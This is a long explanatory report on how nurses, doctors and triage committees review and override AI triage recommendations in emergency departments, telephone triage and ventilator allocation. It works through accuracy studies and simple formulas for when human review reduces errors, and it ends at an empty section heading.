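# Human override and group review of AI-assisted triage in hospitals and the armed forces

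## Triage, AI recommendations and the three layers of human review

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency or likely benefit when a hospital or medical unit cannot treat all of them at once. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, intensive care doctors do it when ventilators run short, and military medics do it after an explosion. They have long used written scales and simple scores. Software now does part of the work. It recommends an urgency level, a score or a priority based on a patient's record or complaint, and a person is supposed to correct that recommendation when it is wrong.

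Staff can correct an AI recommendation at three layers. A single nurse or doctor can override it by replacing it with a different one. Several people can decide together, sometimes by quorum review, where a set number of them must take part or agree before the decision stands. Staff can also escalate a doubtful or disputed case to someone with more authority or expertise. The phrase "human in the loop" covers all three, which obscures the difference between a nurse's two-minute check and a committee's afternoon-long review.

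### Where triage happens

In an emergency department, a nurse usually has a few minutes to triage each patient, using vital signs and whatever the patient can say. Blood results and scans come later. The decision is fairly easy to reverse, because a nurse who notices a waiting patient getting worse can move them up the queue.

Many emergency departments, especially in the United States, use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels. Level 1 is for patients who need a life-saving intervention at once, and level 2 is for high-risk patients, whose vital signs may look deceptively stable. Levels 3 to 5 reflect expected workload as well as danger. The nurse assigns level 3 to patients expected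 to need two or more hospital resources (blood tests, imaging and so on), level 4 to those expected to need one, and level 5 to those expected to need none.

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. According to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, under-triage delays the recognition of life-threatening illness, while over-triage diverts scarce staff and beds to people who could have waited and adds to crowding. Over-triage is usually the safe choice for the patient being assessed, but not necessarily for other patients.

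In an intensive care shortage, doctors have hours rather than minutes to decide, and they have laboratory results. But their decisions are more final, because a patient who doesn't get the last ventilator may die that night. A hospital or state may then adopt crisis standards of care, the rules that apply when there are too few resources to give everyone normal care. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (2025), a scoping review of 27 papers, describes how, during the COVID-19 pandemic, medical staff scored patients and the hospital system then added its own weights when it allocated beds.

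Many of the ventilator plans used the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives zero to four points for each of six organ systems: lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and brain. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher number means worse organ failure. Intensive care specialists devised the score in the 1990s to describe how organ failure develops in patients with sepsis. Its use to rank patients for ventilators came later and goes beyond that original purpose.

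A battlefield medic may have only seconds to assess a casualty, no laboratory, and no idea how many more wounded are coming. A common scheme sorts casualties into immediate, delayed, minimal and expectant. Expectant casualties have wounds so severe that treating them now would lead to other deaths. Medics sort casualties again at each stage of evacuation, so a later medic can correct a wrong category unless the casualty has already died or the helicopter has left with someone else.

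### Kinds of software, and scores that are not AI

The recommendation can come from a risk model, a language model or a fixed score. Risk models learn from past hospital records which combinations of age, vital signs and complaint went with a bad outcome or a high urgency level, and they apply that pattern to the new patient. KATE, a commercial triage support tool, is a risk model. Language models like ChatGPT take free text as input, such as a nurse's note or a patient's own message, and can generate a fluent explanation of their answer. Fixed scores such as SOFA involve no learning, only arithmetic that a doctor can redo by hand.

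These differences affect how a reviewer can check a recommendation. A doctor who doubts a SOFA score can check which organ contributed the points, but a nurse who doubts a risk model may see only a number. A language model supplies reasons, but good prose can make a wrong triage level more convincing. In all three cases, a person receives a ready-made answer and has to decide whether to believe it. The scoping review reports a concern in the literature that clinicians will rely too much on automated results when a model does not communicate its uncertainty. Clinicians could also rely too much on a bare score.

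### One patient, from arrival to final decision

Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 82 and arrives at the emergency department saying she feels tired and dizzy. Her pulse is 88, her blood pressure is a little low and she has a slight fever. The department's risk model recommends ESI level 3. The triage nurse notices that her skin looks mottled. Her daughter mentions that Mrs Hale did the crossword yesterday but cannot name the day of the week today. Mrs Hale also takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the pulse, so 88 is less reassuring than it looks. The nurse overrides the model and assigns level 2. Accepting level 3 would also have been a decision, though a less visible one.

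If the nurse had been unsure, she could have called a senior doctor, which is the everyday form of escalation. Similarly, physicians in the emergency department of the AHEPA hospital in Thessaloniki assign the ESI level and consult a senior colleague when in doubt.

Mrs Hale's age is a reason for caution whatever the software recommends. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) examined 418,025 emergency stays at one American center. It found that patients aged 80 and over died in the emergency department or hospital, or were admitted to intensive care within 24 hours, about twice as often as would be expected for adults under 65 with the same ESI levels.

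By evening Mrs Hale has septic shock. In the worst week of an influenza epidemic, the hospital is working under crisis standards and has one free ventilator for two patients. Her SOFA score is 9: three points for the lungs, three for the circulation, two for the kidneys and one for the brain. The other patient scores 8, so he ranks first. The decision falls to a triage team, a small group that is treating neither patient and can consider more than the score. Suppose it follows the ranking. Mrs Hale's doctor objects that her kidneys have been poor for ten years, so the two points for them don't reflect tonight's illness. He appeals to a review committee, which sits above the triage team. The committee agrees, lowers her score to 7 and gives her the ventilator.

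The override took only a minute of the nurse's attention, while the appeal required a doctor who knew he could appeal, committee members who were awake, and a patient who could survive the wait.

### Measuring whether review works

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. It causes errors of commission, when someone follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the software raised no alarm. If the nurse had entered level 3 for Mrs Hale despite her mottled skin, that would have been an error of commission. If Mrs Hale had got worse in the waiting room and the staff had assumed she was safe because a monitoring program raised no alarm, that would have been an error of omission. People also make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice because they distrust the machine or trust themselves too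 much.

Two rates describe most of a reviewer's performance. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The false override rate is the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Neither means much alone, because a nurse who overrode every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate but would also reject all the sound ones.

Whether review reduces errors also depends on how good the software is. Write *a* for the share of recommendations that are right, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false override rate, and assume (generously) that whoever rejects a wrong level always puts the right one in its place. Review then removes a share (1 − *a*) × *c* of errors and adds a share *a* × *f* of new ones. It lowers the total only if

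*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

Suppose the software is right for 800 patients in 1,000, and the nurses have a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 10%. They correct 120 of the 200 errors and introduce 80 new ones, so the total falls from 200 to 160. If better software is right for 900 patients in 1,000, nurses with the same rates correct 60 errors and introduce 90, so the total rises from 100 to 130.

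This sum treats all errors as equal, but one missed heart attack is worse than many sprained ankles seen too early. Human review can therefore be worth having even where it raises the total number of errors, as long as it catches the dangerous cases. The argument for it still needs a figure for how often the software is wrong.

### How accurate AI triage is without a reviewer

Human triage is less accurate than most patients would guess. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals and estimated that staff had mistriaged about a third. Triage had a sensitivity of 66% for critically ill patients, meaning it missed about one in three.

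The largest recent test of language models on the same scale comes from the Thessaloniki department. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven 2025 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on the records of 39,375 real patients and compared the models' ESI levels with the physicians'. They measured agreement by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The best model, DeepSeek, scored 0.467 and matched the physicians' exact level in about 62% of cases. GPT-5 in its fast mode scored 0.176. For Claude Sonnet 4, the abstract gives 0.467 but the results section gives 0.402. Overall, the models over-triaged.

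A better prompt might have improved these results, since every model was given one fixed prompt that requested the ESI level, a referral clinic in Greek capitals and an admission forecast all at once. The models were also scored against the physicians' own judgment, so some of the "errors" may be cases where the physician was wrong. Results were similar on an easier task. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, drew on 228,104 visits and had GPT-5-mini pick the more urgent of two children from their clinical notes. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

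In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a study that made headlines in AI's favor, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave real cases from a Boston emergency department to OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians and asked each for a list of possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. In the version that *Science* published in April 2026, with 76 patients, o1 named the exact or a very close diagnosis at triage in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for the two physicians; Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield quotes the figures in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. That is nine more patients than the better physician, but the experiment tested only diagnosis, and nobody had to rate how urgently a patient needed care. Brodeur and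 colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that emergency decisions often depend on triage, disposition and immediate management rather than on diagnostic accuracy. Xing adds that the paper does not analyze for which patients the model fails, which a reviewer would want to know. The model dates from December 2024 and is now several generations old.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which drew headlines critical of AI, measured how well OpenAI's consumer health service judged urgency. The researchers tested the service in January 2026, when they logged it as running on GPT-5-mini in thinking mode. They wrote 60 short cases, varied each in 16 ways (the patient's race and gender, for instance), and made the service choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and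 going to the emergency department now. The service under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies.

That number is 33 out of 64 answers, all about two conditions. Worsening asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for the other five. In a further set of textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, a torn aorta), the service under-triaged none of 128. Across both sets, it missed 17%. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases in which the patient could safely have stayed at home. So the service recognized textbook emergencies but struggled with patients who, like Mrs Hale at the triage desk, were getting worse while still talking in full sentences.

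The format of the question and answer also affects the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the unvaried versions of the same 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, the models gave an acceptable level in 82% of answers and under-triaged 17% of answers on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. When the cases were presented as patient messages in ordinary language and the models replied in prose, under-triage on those cases rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter, it was 21%. The graders classed every under-triaged prose answer as "within 24 to 48 hours", but many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a home test gave a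 bad result. The physician who audited a sample did not think that was bad advice.

This weakens the 51.6% figure considerably, but not entirely. With the measurements and the original prompt, the newer models recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient every time, whereas ChatGPT Health had failed in 13 of 16 variants with the same measurements. When the models had only the symptoms, most of their answers fell short of the answer key in every format, and it is fair to ask whether the key was right in that case.

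Some reported figures are much better but deserve less weight. Albalawi and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 recognized 94.5% of high-urgency cases in simulated conversations between nurse and patient. But another model had written those conversations with the correct ESI level in its instructions, so the dialogue may well have made the level easier to recognize than it would be with real patients. For risk models, *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* cites an accuracy of 75.7% for KATE and 59.8% for nurses. This comparison is secondhand but plausible given the mistriage rate that Sax and colleagues found.

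If agreement with the physicians counts as correctness, the software was right in 62% of cases in Thessaloniki and 82% in the replication. By the inequality above, reviewers reduce errors at 62% accuracy if their catch rate is more than 1.6 times their false override rate, and at 82% if it is more than 4.5 times. Both percentages are for software working alone on written cases. As of July 2025, the scoping review had found no study that tested an AI triage model prospectively, on patients as they arrived.

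## How an individual clinician overrides a recommendation

In an emergency department, a nurse reads the software's recommendation and either accepts it or assigns a different triage level. Whether she catches a mistake depends partly on her skill, but also on when she sees the recommendation and whether she expects to get in trouble for rejecting it.

*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI triage tool that nine emergency departments in Shanghai were piloting in the summer of 2025. The tool took vital signs from the hospital's information system, analyzed the wording of the patient's complaint and recommended one of four levels based on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). The nurse could accept, question or override the recommendation based on direct observation, professional judgment and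 the hospital's rules. The nurse was responsible for the final decision, and physicians did not routinely take part until triage was over. The tool did not update its rules in real time, so a nurse who overrode it could expect the same recommendation for the next similar patient.

### What the nurse sees, and when

Some screens show only a recommended triage level, and others add reasons. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes TriageGO, an American tool that displays a recommended level within seconds, along with an explanation in plain language. The software uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input contributed to the prediction, then turns the results into sentences. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, found that clinicians prefer summaries like these to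 technical graphics, which they find burdensome. In Shanghai, too, nurses who found their tool's reasons clearer had a higher opinion of it.

But an explanation can only cover the software's inputs. TriageGO uses age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems. It doesn't receive information about Mrs Hale's mottled skin or her daughter's remark about the crossword. A nurse's best reasons for overriding are often observations like these, so an explanation can describe the model accurately and still omit what matters most about the patient.

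TriageGO gives its advice before the nurse assigns a level. The risk model KATE serves more as a check on the nurse's choice. At UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, the nurse enters the patient's data and KATE alerts the nurse if a different level may fit better, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*. At Inspira Health, another hospital group, real-time notices appear when the nurse's ESI score does not match the patient's risk, Becker's Hospital Review reports.

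Whether the nurse makes her own judgment before or after seeing the software's advice affects which errors to expect. If the advice comes first, the main risk is an error of commission. If the software only issues an alert when it disagrees with her, the main risk is an error of omission, because the software may have missed the same thing she did. Researchers have tested whether judging first helps people catch errors. Whether or not it does, it gives the hospital a record of the nurse's unaided judgment, which is needed to tell whether she agreed with the software or merely deferred to its advice.

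### Accepting, rejecting and giving a reason

Rejecting a recommendation can take more work than accepting it. *Mobile Decision Support Tool for Emergency Departments and Mass Casualty Incidents (EDIT)* describes a system for chemical accidents in which patients enter their own information at a kiosk. The nurse scans a patient's barcode, reads the recommendation, and agrees or disagrees. A nurse who disagrees must also give a rationale. It is reasonable to record this, but the extra step makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing when the nurse has the least time.

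A short menu of reason codes would reduce the burden. For Mrs Hale the codes might be "patient's appearance", "medicine masks vital signs" and "information from family". A hospital can count codes, and twenty overrides in a month for masked vital signs would suggest that the model should account for beta blockers. A hurried nurse, though, will pick whatever is at the top of the menu. A free-text box avoids this, but somebody has to read the entries.

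If clinicians don't have to give a reason for an override, much of the record may be missing. The best evidence comes from the Netherlands Triage Standard, a rule-based questionnaire that does not learn from data. Dutch nurses use this software when patients phone for a doctor at night or on weekends. The nurse first checks for immediate danger to life, then chooses one of 56 main complaints and enters the caller's answers, and the software assigns an urgency level with a maximum response time. She can raise or lower the level, often after consulting the supervising general practitioner (GP). She is supposed to record her reason, but she can finish the call without doing so.

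Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, listened to recordings of calls about possible strokes. In around 20% of calls, they could hear that the nurse had overruled the software but could not establish the final urgency because she had not entered it. In their example, the software recommended care within three hours, and the nurse told the caller she was sending an ambulance immediately but did not change the urgency level in the system. Anyone who read only the log would have counted these calls as acceptances of the software's recommendation. Three experienced GPs had to work out what the nurses had decided.

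A nurse can also get a different urgency level without overriding anything, by choosing another main complaint or interpreting an answer differently. *Tinkering and overruling the computer decision support system*, a qualitative study of telephone triage nurses, names both strategies in its title. The choice of complaint probably matters a good deal. Among stroke callers whom the software rated low urgency, nurses had entered 17% under "dizziness", compared with 3% of those it rated high urgency. Some of that gap must reflect real differences between patients. Still, a nurse who suspects a stroke in a dizzy caller can easily get a higher level by choosing a different complaint, and the log will record no override.

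### Who reads the record

Staff at UMass Memorial feared that managers would use KATE, an AI triage tool, to punish them. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that the hospital group worked with the Massachusetts Nurses Association and the local union to make clear that nurses have the final say and will not get into trouble for overriding the tool.

A promise like that doesn't address a nurse's fear of blame for accepting advice that turns out to be wrong. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals test protections for nurses who follow the rules in good faith when the AI is mistaken. In their survey of 162 nurses, those who felt safer using, questioning or reporting concerns about the tool also viewed it more favorably. This is weak evidence about overrides because the survey measured attitudes and intentions at a single point in time, not whether nurses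 who felt safer overrode the tool more often.

Stories about overrides can also mislead staff. A senior nursing director at UMass Memorial told TechTarget about a nurse who disagreed with KATE in its first weeks of use. About 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure, and the nurse concluded that KATE had been right. The director said the staff were "definitely sold at that point". Correct overrides rarely produce such stories, because nothing dramatic happens when a nurse moves a patient up the queue and a doctor treats him in time.

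Tokyo's telephone triage service used its records more systematically. *Revision of the Protocol of the Telephone Triage System in Tokyo, Japan* gives the rules physicians used to revise the urgency category of each symptom code. A code became a candidate for a less urgent category if staff had downgraded more than 30% of its cases, or if more than 70% of the patients sent on to the ambulance dispatcher under a top-urgency code were mild cases on arrival at the hospital. The physicians dropped the candidate if any patient with that code had arrived dead or severely ill. A less urgent code became a candidate for the top category if any patient with that code had arrived dead or severely ill. Several emergency physicians reviewed each change before it took effect.

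The check on outcomes matters because a nurse's downgrade may be wrong. If developers retrained a model on overrides alone, treating each one as correct, the model would learn the nurses' mistakes along with their corrections.

### Four ways to divide the decision

Suppose again that the software recommends level 3 for Mrs Hale and the nurse wants level 2. What happens next depends on how much authority the hospital gives the recommendation and the override.

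In Shanghai, as with TriageGO, the recommended level takes effect only when the nurse confirms it. This gives her a chance to catch an error before it reaches the queue, whether the level is too urgent or not urgent enough. However, a tired nurse can still confirm many recommendations in a row without reading them, and a patient has no level until a nurse confirms one.

In the opposite design, advice takes effect unless someone vetoes it. Mrs Hale joins the queue at level 3 immediately, and the nurse must step in to move her. This guards against delay and forgotten patients but protects poorly against wrong advice, because if the nurse is interrupted, the advice stands as if she had agreed. The design is safer where the automatic change can only raise urgency. *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests* describes an ambulance system that automatically upgrades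 some requests, typically from routine to urgent, when a patient has ongoing chest pain or a worrying vital-signs score. Operators also adjust codes up or down. An unnoticed mistaken upgrade sends an ambulance too soon, which harms someone only if another patient needed it more.

A hospital could also let nurses raise urgency but not lower it. The nurse could then move Mrs Hale up to level 2, but if the software had recommended level 2, she could not have moved her down to 3. This guards against under-triage by the reviewer, since no patient can be assigned a lower urgency than the software recommended. However, nobody can correct the software's over-triage.

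*Betting Against the Odds*, a study of risk assessment for convicted offenders, examines a scored instrument with a softer version of this rule. The instrument's guide lets assessors lower a risk category by at most one step but raise it by any number of steps. The study hypothesizes that such a rule may lead assessors to see upward overrides as more relevant than downward ones, and so to make more of them.

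*Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* (Spek, Venekamp and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,833 breathless callers who were triaged with the Dutch software. Nurses, often after consulting a GP, changed the software's urgency level for 553 callers and lowered it for 325 of them. Of the 305 callers with a life-threatening condition, 170 had a high urgency before these changes and 165 after, a difference that could easily be chance. A strict rule that nurses may only raise the level would have kept that number at 170 or higher, but it would also have blocked the downgrades that spared other callers an unnecessary emergency response.

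The fourth design holds a decision until a second person agrees. According to *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, Dutch triage assistants may deviate from the recommended urgency after consulting the attending GP, although Spek and colleagues describe the consultation as optional. If only overrides need a second person, the hold guards against one nurse's mistaken override, but it also makes overriding slower than accepting and so may discourage correct overrides. Mrs Hale would wait at level 3 while the nurse looked for a doctor, unless the rules gave her the more urgent of the two levels in the meantime.

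A hospital could require a second person only when the nurse wants to lower the urgency, which would guard against mistaken downgrades without banning them all. But a second person isn't necessarily more cautious. In *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety*, emergency physicians reviewed the software's advice on 15,196 calls to a nurse phone line. They lowered the urgency in 34% of calls and raised it in 10%.

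### When review lowers the number of errors

Four quantities determine whether any of these designs reduces errors: the software's error rate (*e*), the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers replace with right decisions (*d*), the false override rate (*f*), and the share of false overrides that end in a wrong decision (*h*).

As a share of all patients, review then removes *e* × *d* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h* new ones. It lowers the total only if

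*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h*.

Solving for *e* gives the break-even error rate, above which review reduces errors:

(*f* × *h*) / (*d* + *f* × *h*).

The earlier inequality for catch rates is the special case in which *d* equals the catch rate and *h* is 1, meaning that every false override produces an error. This is true by definition on a five-level scale with one right answer per patient. But a false override can be harmless, for example when a nurse moves a patient from level 4 to level 5 and both levels lead to the same fast-track room, or when a doctor corrects the mistake before it matters.

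In a simulation at Imperial College, clinicians rejected 83% of wrong recommendations (*d* = 0.83) and 29% of sound ones (*f* = 0.29). If one false override in ten ends in a wrong decision (*h* = 0.1), the break-even error rate is 0.029 / 0.859, or about 3.4%. At that rate, the software is wrong for 34 patients in 1,000. Reviewers correct 28 of those errors, but they also reject about 280 of the 966 sound recommendations, and 28 of those rejections become new errors. Review therefore reduces the total number of errors only if the software is wrong more often than that.

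The break-even rate is sensitive to the assumptions. The 83% is a rejection rate, so using it for *d* assumes that clinicians replace every wrong recommendation they reject with a right decision. But a nurse might reject level 3 for a patient who needs level 1 and enter level 2. If only half of the rejections led to the right decision, *d* would be about 0.42 and the break-even rate 6.5%. The value of *h* is a guess, and it affects the result even more. If every false override ended in a wrong decision, the break-even rate would rise to 26%. Review would then still do more good than harm at the 38% disagreement rate from Thessaloniki, but not at the 18% error rate that newer models showed on written cases with the original prompt.

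### When one error is worse than another

Like the earlier inequality, this formula treats all errors as equal. To weight them, let *r* be the harm of the average error that review removes, divided by the harm of the average error that it adds. The break-even rate becomes

(*f* × *h*) / (*r* × *d* + *f* × *h*).

Suppose under-triage is five times as harmful as over-triage. If reviewers mostly correct under-triage and their false overrides mostly raise patients' priority, *r* is 5 and the threshold falls from 3.4% to 0.7%. If they mostly correct over-triage and their false overrides mostly lower patients' priority, *r* is one fifth and the threshold rises to 15%. Reviewers with the same rates can therefore be well worth having or not, depending on the direction of their mistakes.

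Medical Xpress (2020) reports on a Dutch study of real calls about chest discomfort from 2,023 people, of whom 285 had acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related emergency) or another life-threatening event. The software rated the urgency too low for 27% of these 285 patients, compared with 14% after the nurses' overrides, or about 37 fewer people. But among the other 1,738 callers, the share rated high urgency rose from 57% to 66%, or roughly 155 more people. Total errors therefore rose from about 1,070 to about 1,190.

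The nurses' overrides increased the total number of triage errors but cut the number of dangerous misses almost in half, adding about four unnecessary high-urgency responses for each miss avoided. This is worthwhile if a missed emergency is more than about four times as harmful as a false alarm, which seems likely on an ordinary night but is less clear when only one ambulance is free.

Among breathless callers, by contrast, the overrides reduced the total number of errors by about 60, because fewer people without an emergency received a high urgency rating, but they did not help callers in real danger. A hospital that counted all errors equally would have praised the staff who made these overrides and retrained the nurses who handled chest pain.

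### Why the override rate proves little

Hospitals can easily count overrides, and it is tempting to treat a low rate as proof that the software is good or that nurses are deferring to it. It proves neither. If *c* is the catch rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers override is

*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The override rate depends on how often the software is wrong, how often nurses catch its errors, and how often they override correct recommendations. Suppose a log shows that nurses overrode 50 of 1,000 recommendations. The software may have been wrong 50 times, with the nurses catching every error. It may have been wrong 300 times, with the nurses catching only 50 of the errors and leaving 250 patients at the wrong triage level. Or it may have been right every time, and all 50 overrides were mistakes.

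In the Dutch studies, where the correct answers were known, the override rate was a poor guide to how much overrides improved triage. Nurses overruled the software in 13% of calls about chest discomfort and 43% of calls about possible stroke. The share of serious cases given an adequate urgency rose by almost the same amount in both groups, from 73% to 86% for chest discomfort and from 72% to 86% for possible stroke. For breathless callers, nurses overruled the software in 30% of calls, but the share of serious cases given an adequate urgency did not rise.

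Finding out whether a triage decision was correct takes work. Erkelens and colleagues had to ask the patients' own GPs for the final diagnoses, and could not get them for a quarter of the recordings. A hospital that wants to judge its overrides needs to follow up accepted recommendations in this way as well as overridden ones, because the accepted ones include the errors that nobody caught.

A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. In *Clinician-led secondary triage in England’s urgent care delivery*, clinicians who triaged calls a second time changed the urgency in about 85% of them, mostly downward. The clinician who took the call was by far the strongest predictor of an urgent outcome. The odds of choosing one varied by a factor of 55 across the middle 95% of clinicians. With differences that large, a new staff roster may change a service's override rate even if the software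 and the patients stay the same.

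## Triage teams and committees: decisions by more than one person

When clinicians decide alone, a patient's priority can depend heavily on who is on shift. Hospitals can reduce that dependence by having several people decide together. Many crisis plans do this for the gravest choices, so that a triage team rather than the bedside doctor decides who gets a scarce ventilator.

### Why the decision leaves the bedside

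A bedside doctor owes her best efforts to her own patient. In a shortage, someone must also judge whether another patient would gain more from the same ventilator, and she can't do that impartially while advocating for her own. *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020), by the University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group, therefore assigns all crisis allocation decisions to a third party. The attending physician can then keep trying to prolong the patient's life and relieve suffering with whatever the hospital can spare. RUHS (2021), a hospital system in Riverside, California, also uses a separate team to preserve the relationship between patient and physician.

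A separate team should also be more even-handed. If every doctor ranked her own patients, those with the most persuasive doctors would do best.

Distance from the patient makes triage decisions easier to bear, but the team loses what it could learn by looking. *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* (Butler, Webster and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 21 of the 41 clinicians and ethicists who had rehearsed triage in Washington State. One physician thought such decisions very hard to make at the bedside and valued a team that could treat the details impersonally. Another missed looking through the window to see whether somebody seemed well or ill. A triage team ranking Mrs Hale would have her organ scores but would not have seen her mottled skin.

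### Who sits on the team

The University of California plan puts a triage officer in charge, ideally a senior physician with long experience of critical illness. Where staffing allows, the officer works with at least one other licensed clinician, such as an intensive care nurse, and an administrator who gathers data and tracks free ventilators. None of them may treat the patients on the list while serving on the team. The hospital needs a roster large enough to cover day and night in shifts of no more than 13 hours.

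The triage officer sets each patient's priority and allocates the ventilators, while the rest of the team supplies information and support. A hospital that wants several people to judge each case has to write that into its rules, because adding people to the team does not guarantee it.

The review committee above the team has a broader membership, which under the plan should include triage officers and team members, the chief medical or nursing officer, and people from bioethics, legal affairs, diversity and inclusion, critical care and palliative care. The committee should also resemble the population the hospital serves, and the plan suggests including a lay member from outside the staff. The committee hears appeals and automatically checks certain decisions, such as moving a ventilator from one patient to another. Because some of its members come from the triage teams, it is not fully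 independent of them.

Small hospitals may struggle to staff even a triage team. An emergency physician in the Washington interviews said that the region had only one ethicist and that the clinicians who might join a team all had full-time jobs already.

### What planners tell the team and what they withhold

Under the California plan, the officer calculates each patient's score from SOFA and any other illnesses that make short-term survival unlikely. The officer also knows how many ventilators are free, and decides with the hospital's command center which priority levels will get one. The officer does not consider quality of life, years of life left, social worth, or whether the patient is a prisoner or an undocumented immigrant.

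The Washington planners took the opposite view on two points. Their teams did not see SOFA scores, because the score had predicted survival poorly in COVID-19 patients and might disadvantage some racial groups. The teams also didn't know how many beds were left. One critical care physician was glad not to know, because it is hard to rank a patient on prognosis alone while keeping track of how many beds have been filled. Another was unsure whether knowing would have helped.

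The Washington form also left out sex, race and ethnicity to reduce the influence of prejudice. It kept age and serious long-term illness, which also attract prejudice but help predict who will survive. People also make their own assumptions about missing details. An ethicist recalled that the team immediately started calling its first patient "he", although the form didn't give the patient's sex.

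A hospital with AI triage software would likewise have to choose between showing the team the software's recommendation, which adds information, and hiding it to protect the team's own judgment.

### Rehearsals in Washington State

In *Functionality of Scarce Healthcare Resource Triage Teams During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022) tested whether triage teams can do their job. Between December 2020 and February 2021 they ran 12 video sessions, each with at least two experienced clinicians and someone with a background in bioethics. They excluded one session because its team had mistaken a list of example cases for strict definitions. The other 11 teams had 37 members, usually three or four per team.

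The cases came from real patients in intensive care at a Seattle hospital in 2020. For each one, a researcher picked a random day of the stay and filled in a form with what the hospital knew that day: age, serious long-term illnesses, the reason for admission, the state of the lungs, and whether the patient was getting better or worse. The team had 90 minutes to work through as many forms as it chose. It first judged whether the patient was likely to leave the hospital alive with full treatment, then placed the patient in one of five priority categories. Because the hospital had not run out of capacity, the researchers could compare the predictions with what happened to patients who received full care.

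Teams took a median of 102 seconds per case, and the middle half of cases took between 50 and 268 seconds. Three senior people therefore spent about as long on a ventilator patient as a triage nurse spends on a new arrival. These times include only discussion of the patient, not filling in the form or debating procedure.

The predictions matched survival in 71% of cases, and 10 of the 11 teams did better than chance. The teams foresaw 55.5% of the deaths and 80.3% of the survivals, and 67.4% of the patients they expected to die did die. These figures imply that about 42% of the reviewed cases ended in death. A team that predicted survival for everybody without reading the forms would have been right about 58% of the time, so reading and discussing the forms improved the teams' accuracy by roughly 13 percentage points.

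In 1,000 such cases, the teams would expect about 350 patients to die, but about 114 of them would live with full treatment. These 114 patients are the ones most likely to lose a ventilator through a team's error.

The categories separated patients by survival better at the top of the ranking than at the bottom. In the first eight sessions, a median of 78% of the patients in the highest category survived, against 42% in the next, 29% in the third and 33% in the fourth. A fifth category was for conditions with an exceptionally poor outlook, such as persistent coma, but half of the patients placed in it survived. Several teams hadn't understood how to use it. On these results, a hospital could put some trust in a team's first choices for a ventilator but very little in its ranking of the lowest-priority patients.

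The researchers also asked whether different teams would put the same patient in the same category. They used kappa, the measure from the Thessaloniki study, which compares the observed agreement, *p*, with the agreement expected by chance, *q*:

kappa = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

Suppose two teams each sort the same 100 patients into "likely to live" and "likely to die", with 50 in each group, and they agree on 80 patients. If they had tossed coins instead, they would have agreed on about 50. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

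On the weighted version, the Washington teams scored 0.53, a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Whether a patient near the border between two categories got a ventilator could therefore have depended on which team decided. Agreement was 0.51 in the first eight sessions and 0.67 in the last three, after the researchers had redrawn the categories and given the teams worked examples. The examples may have helped, but three sessions are too few to be confident.

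Opinions varied on how useful the ethicist was. One critical care physician found the ethicist almost superfluous once the forms were designed, because the forms left so little to discuss. Another said that the ethicist had made the team ask whether a patient's age mattered, and that the difference between 62 and 67 mostly did not.

### Rehearsals in the Netherlands

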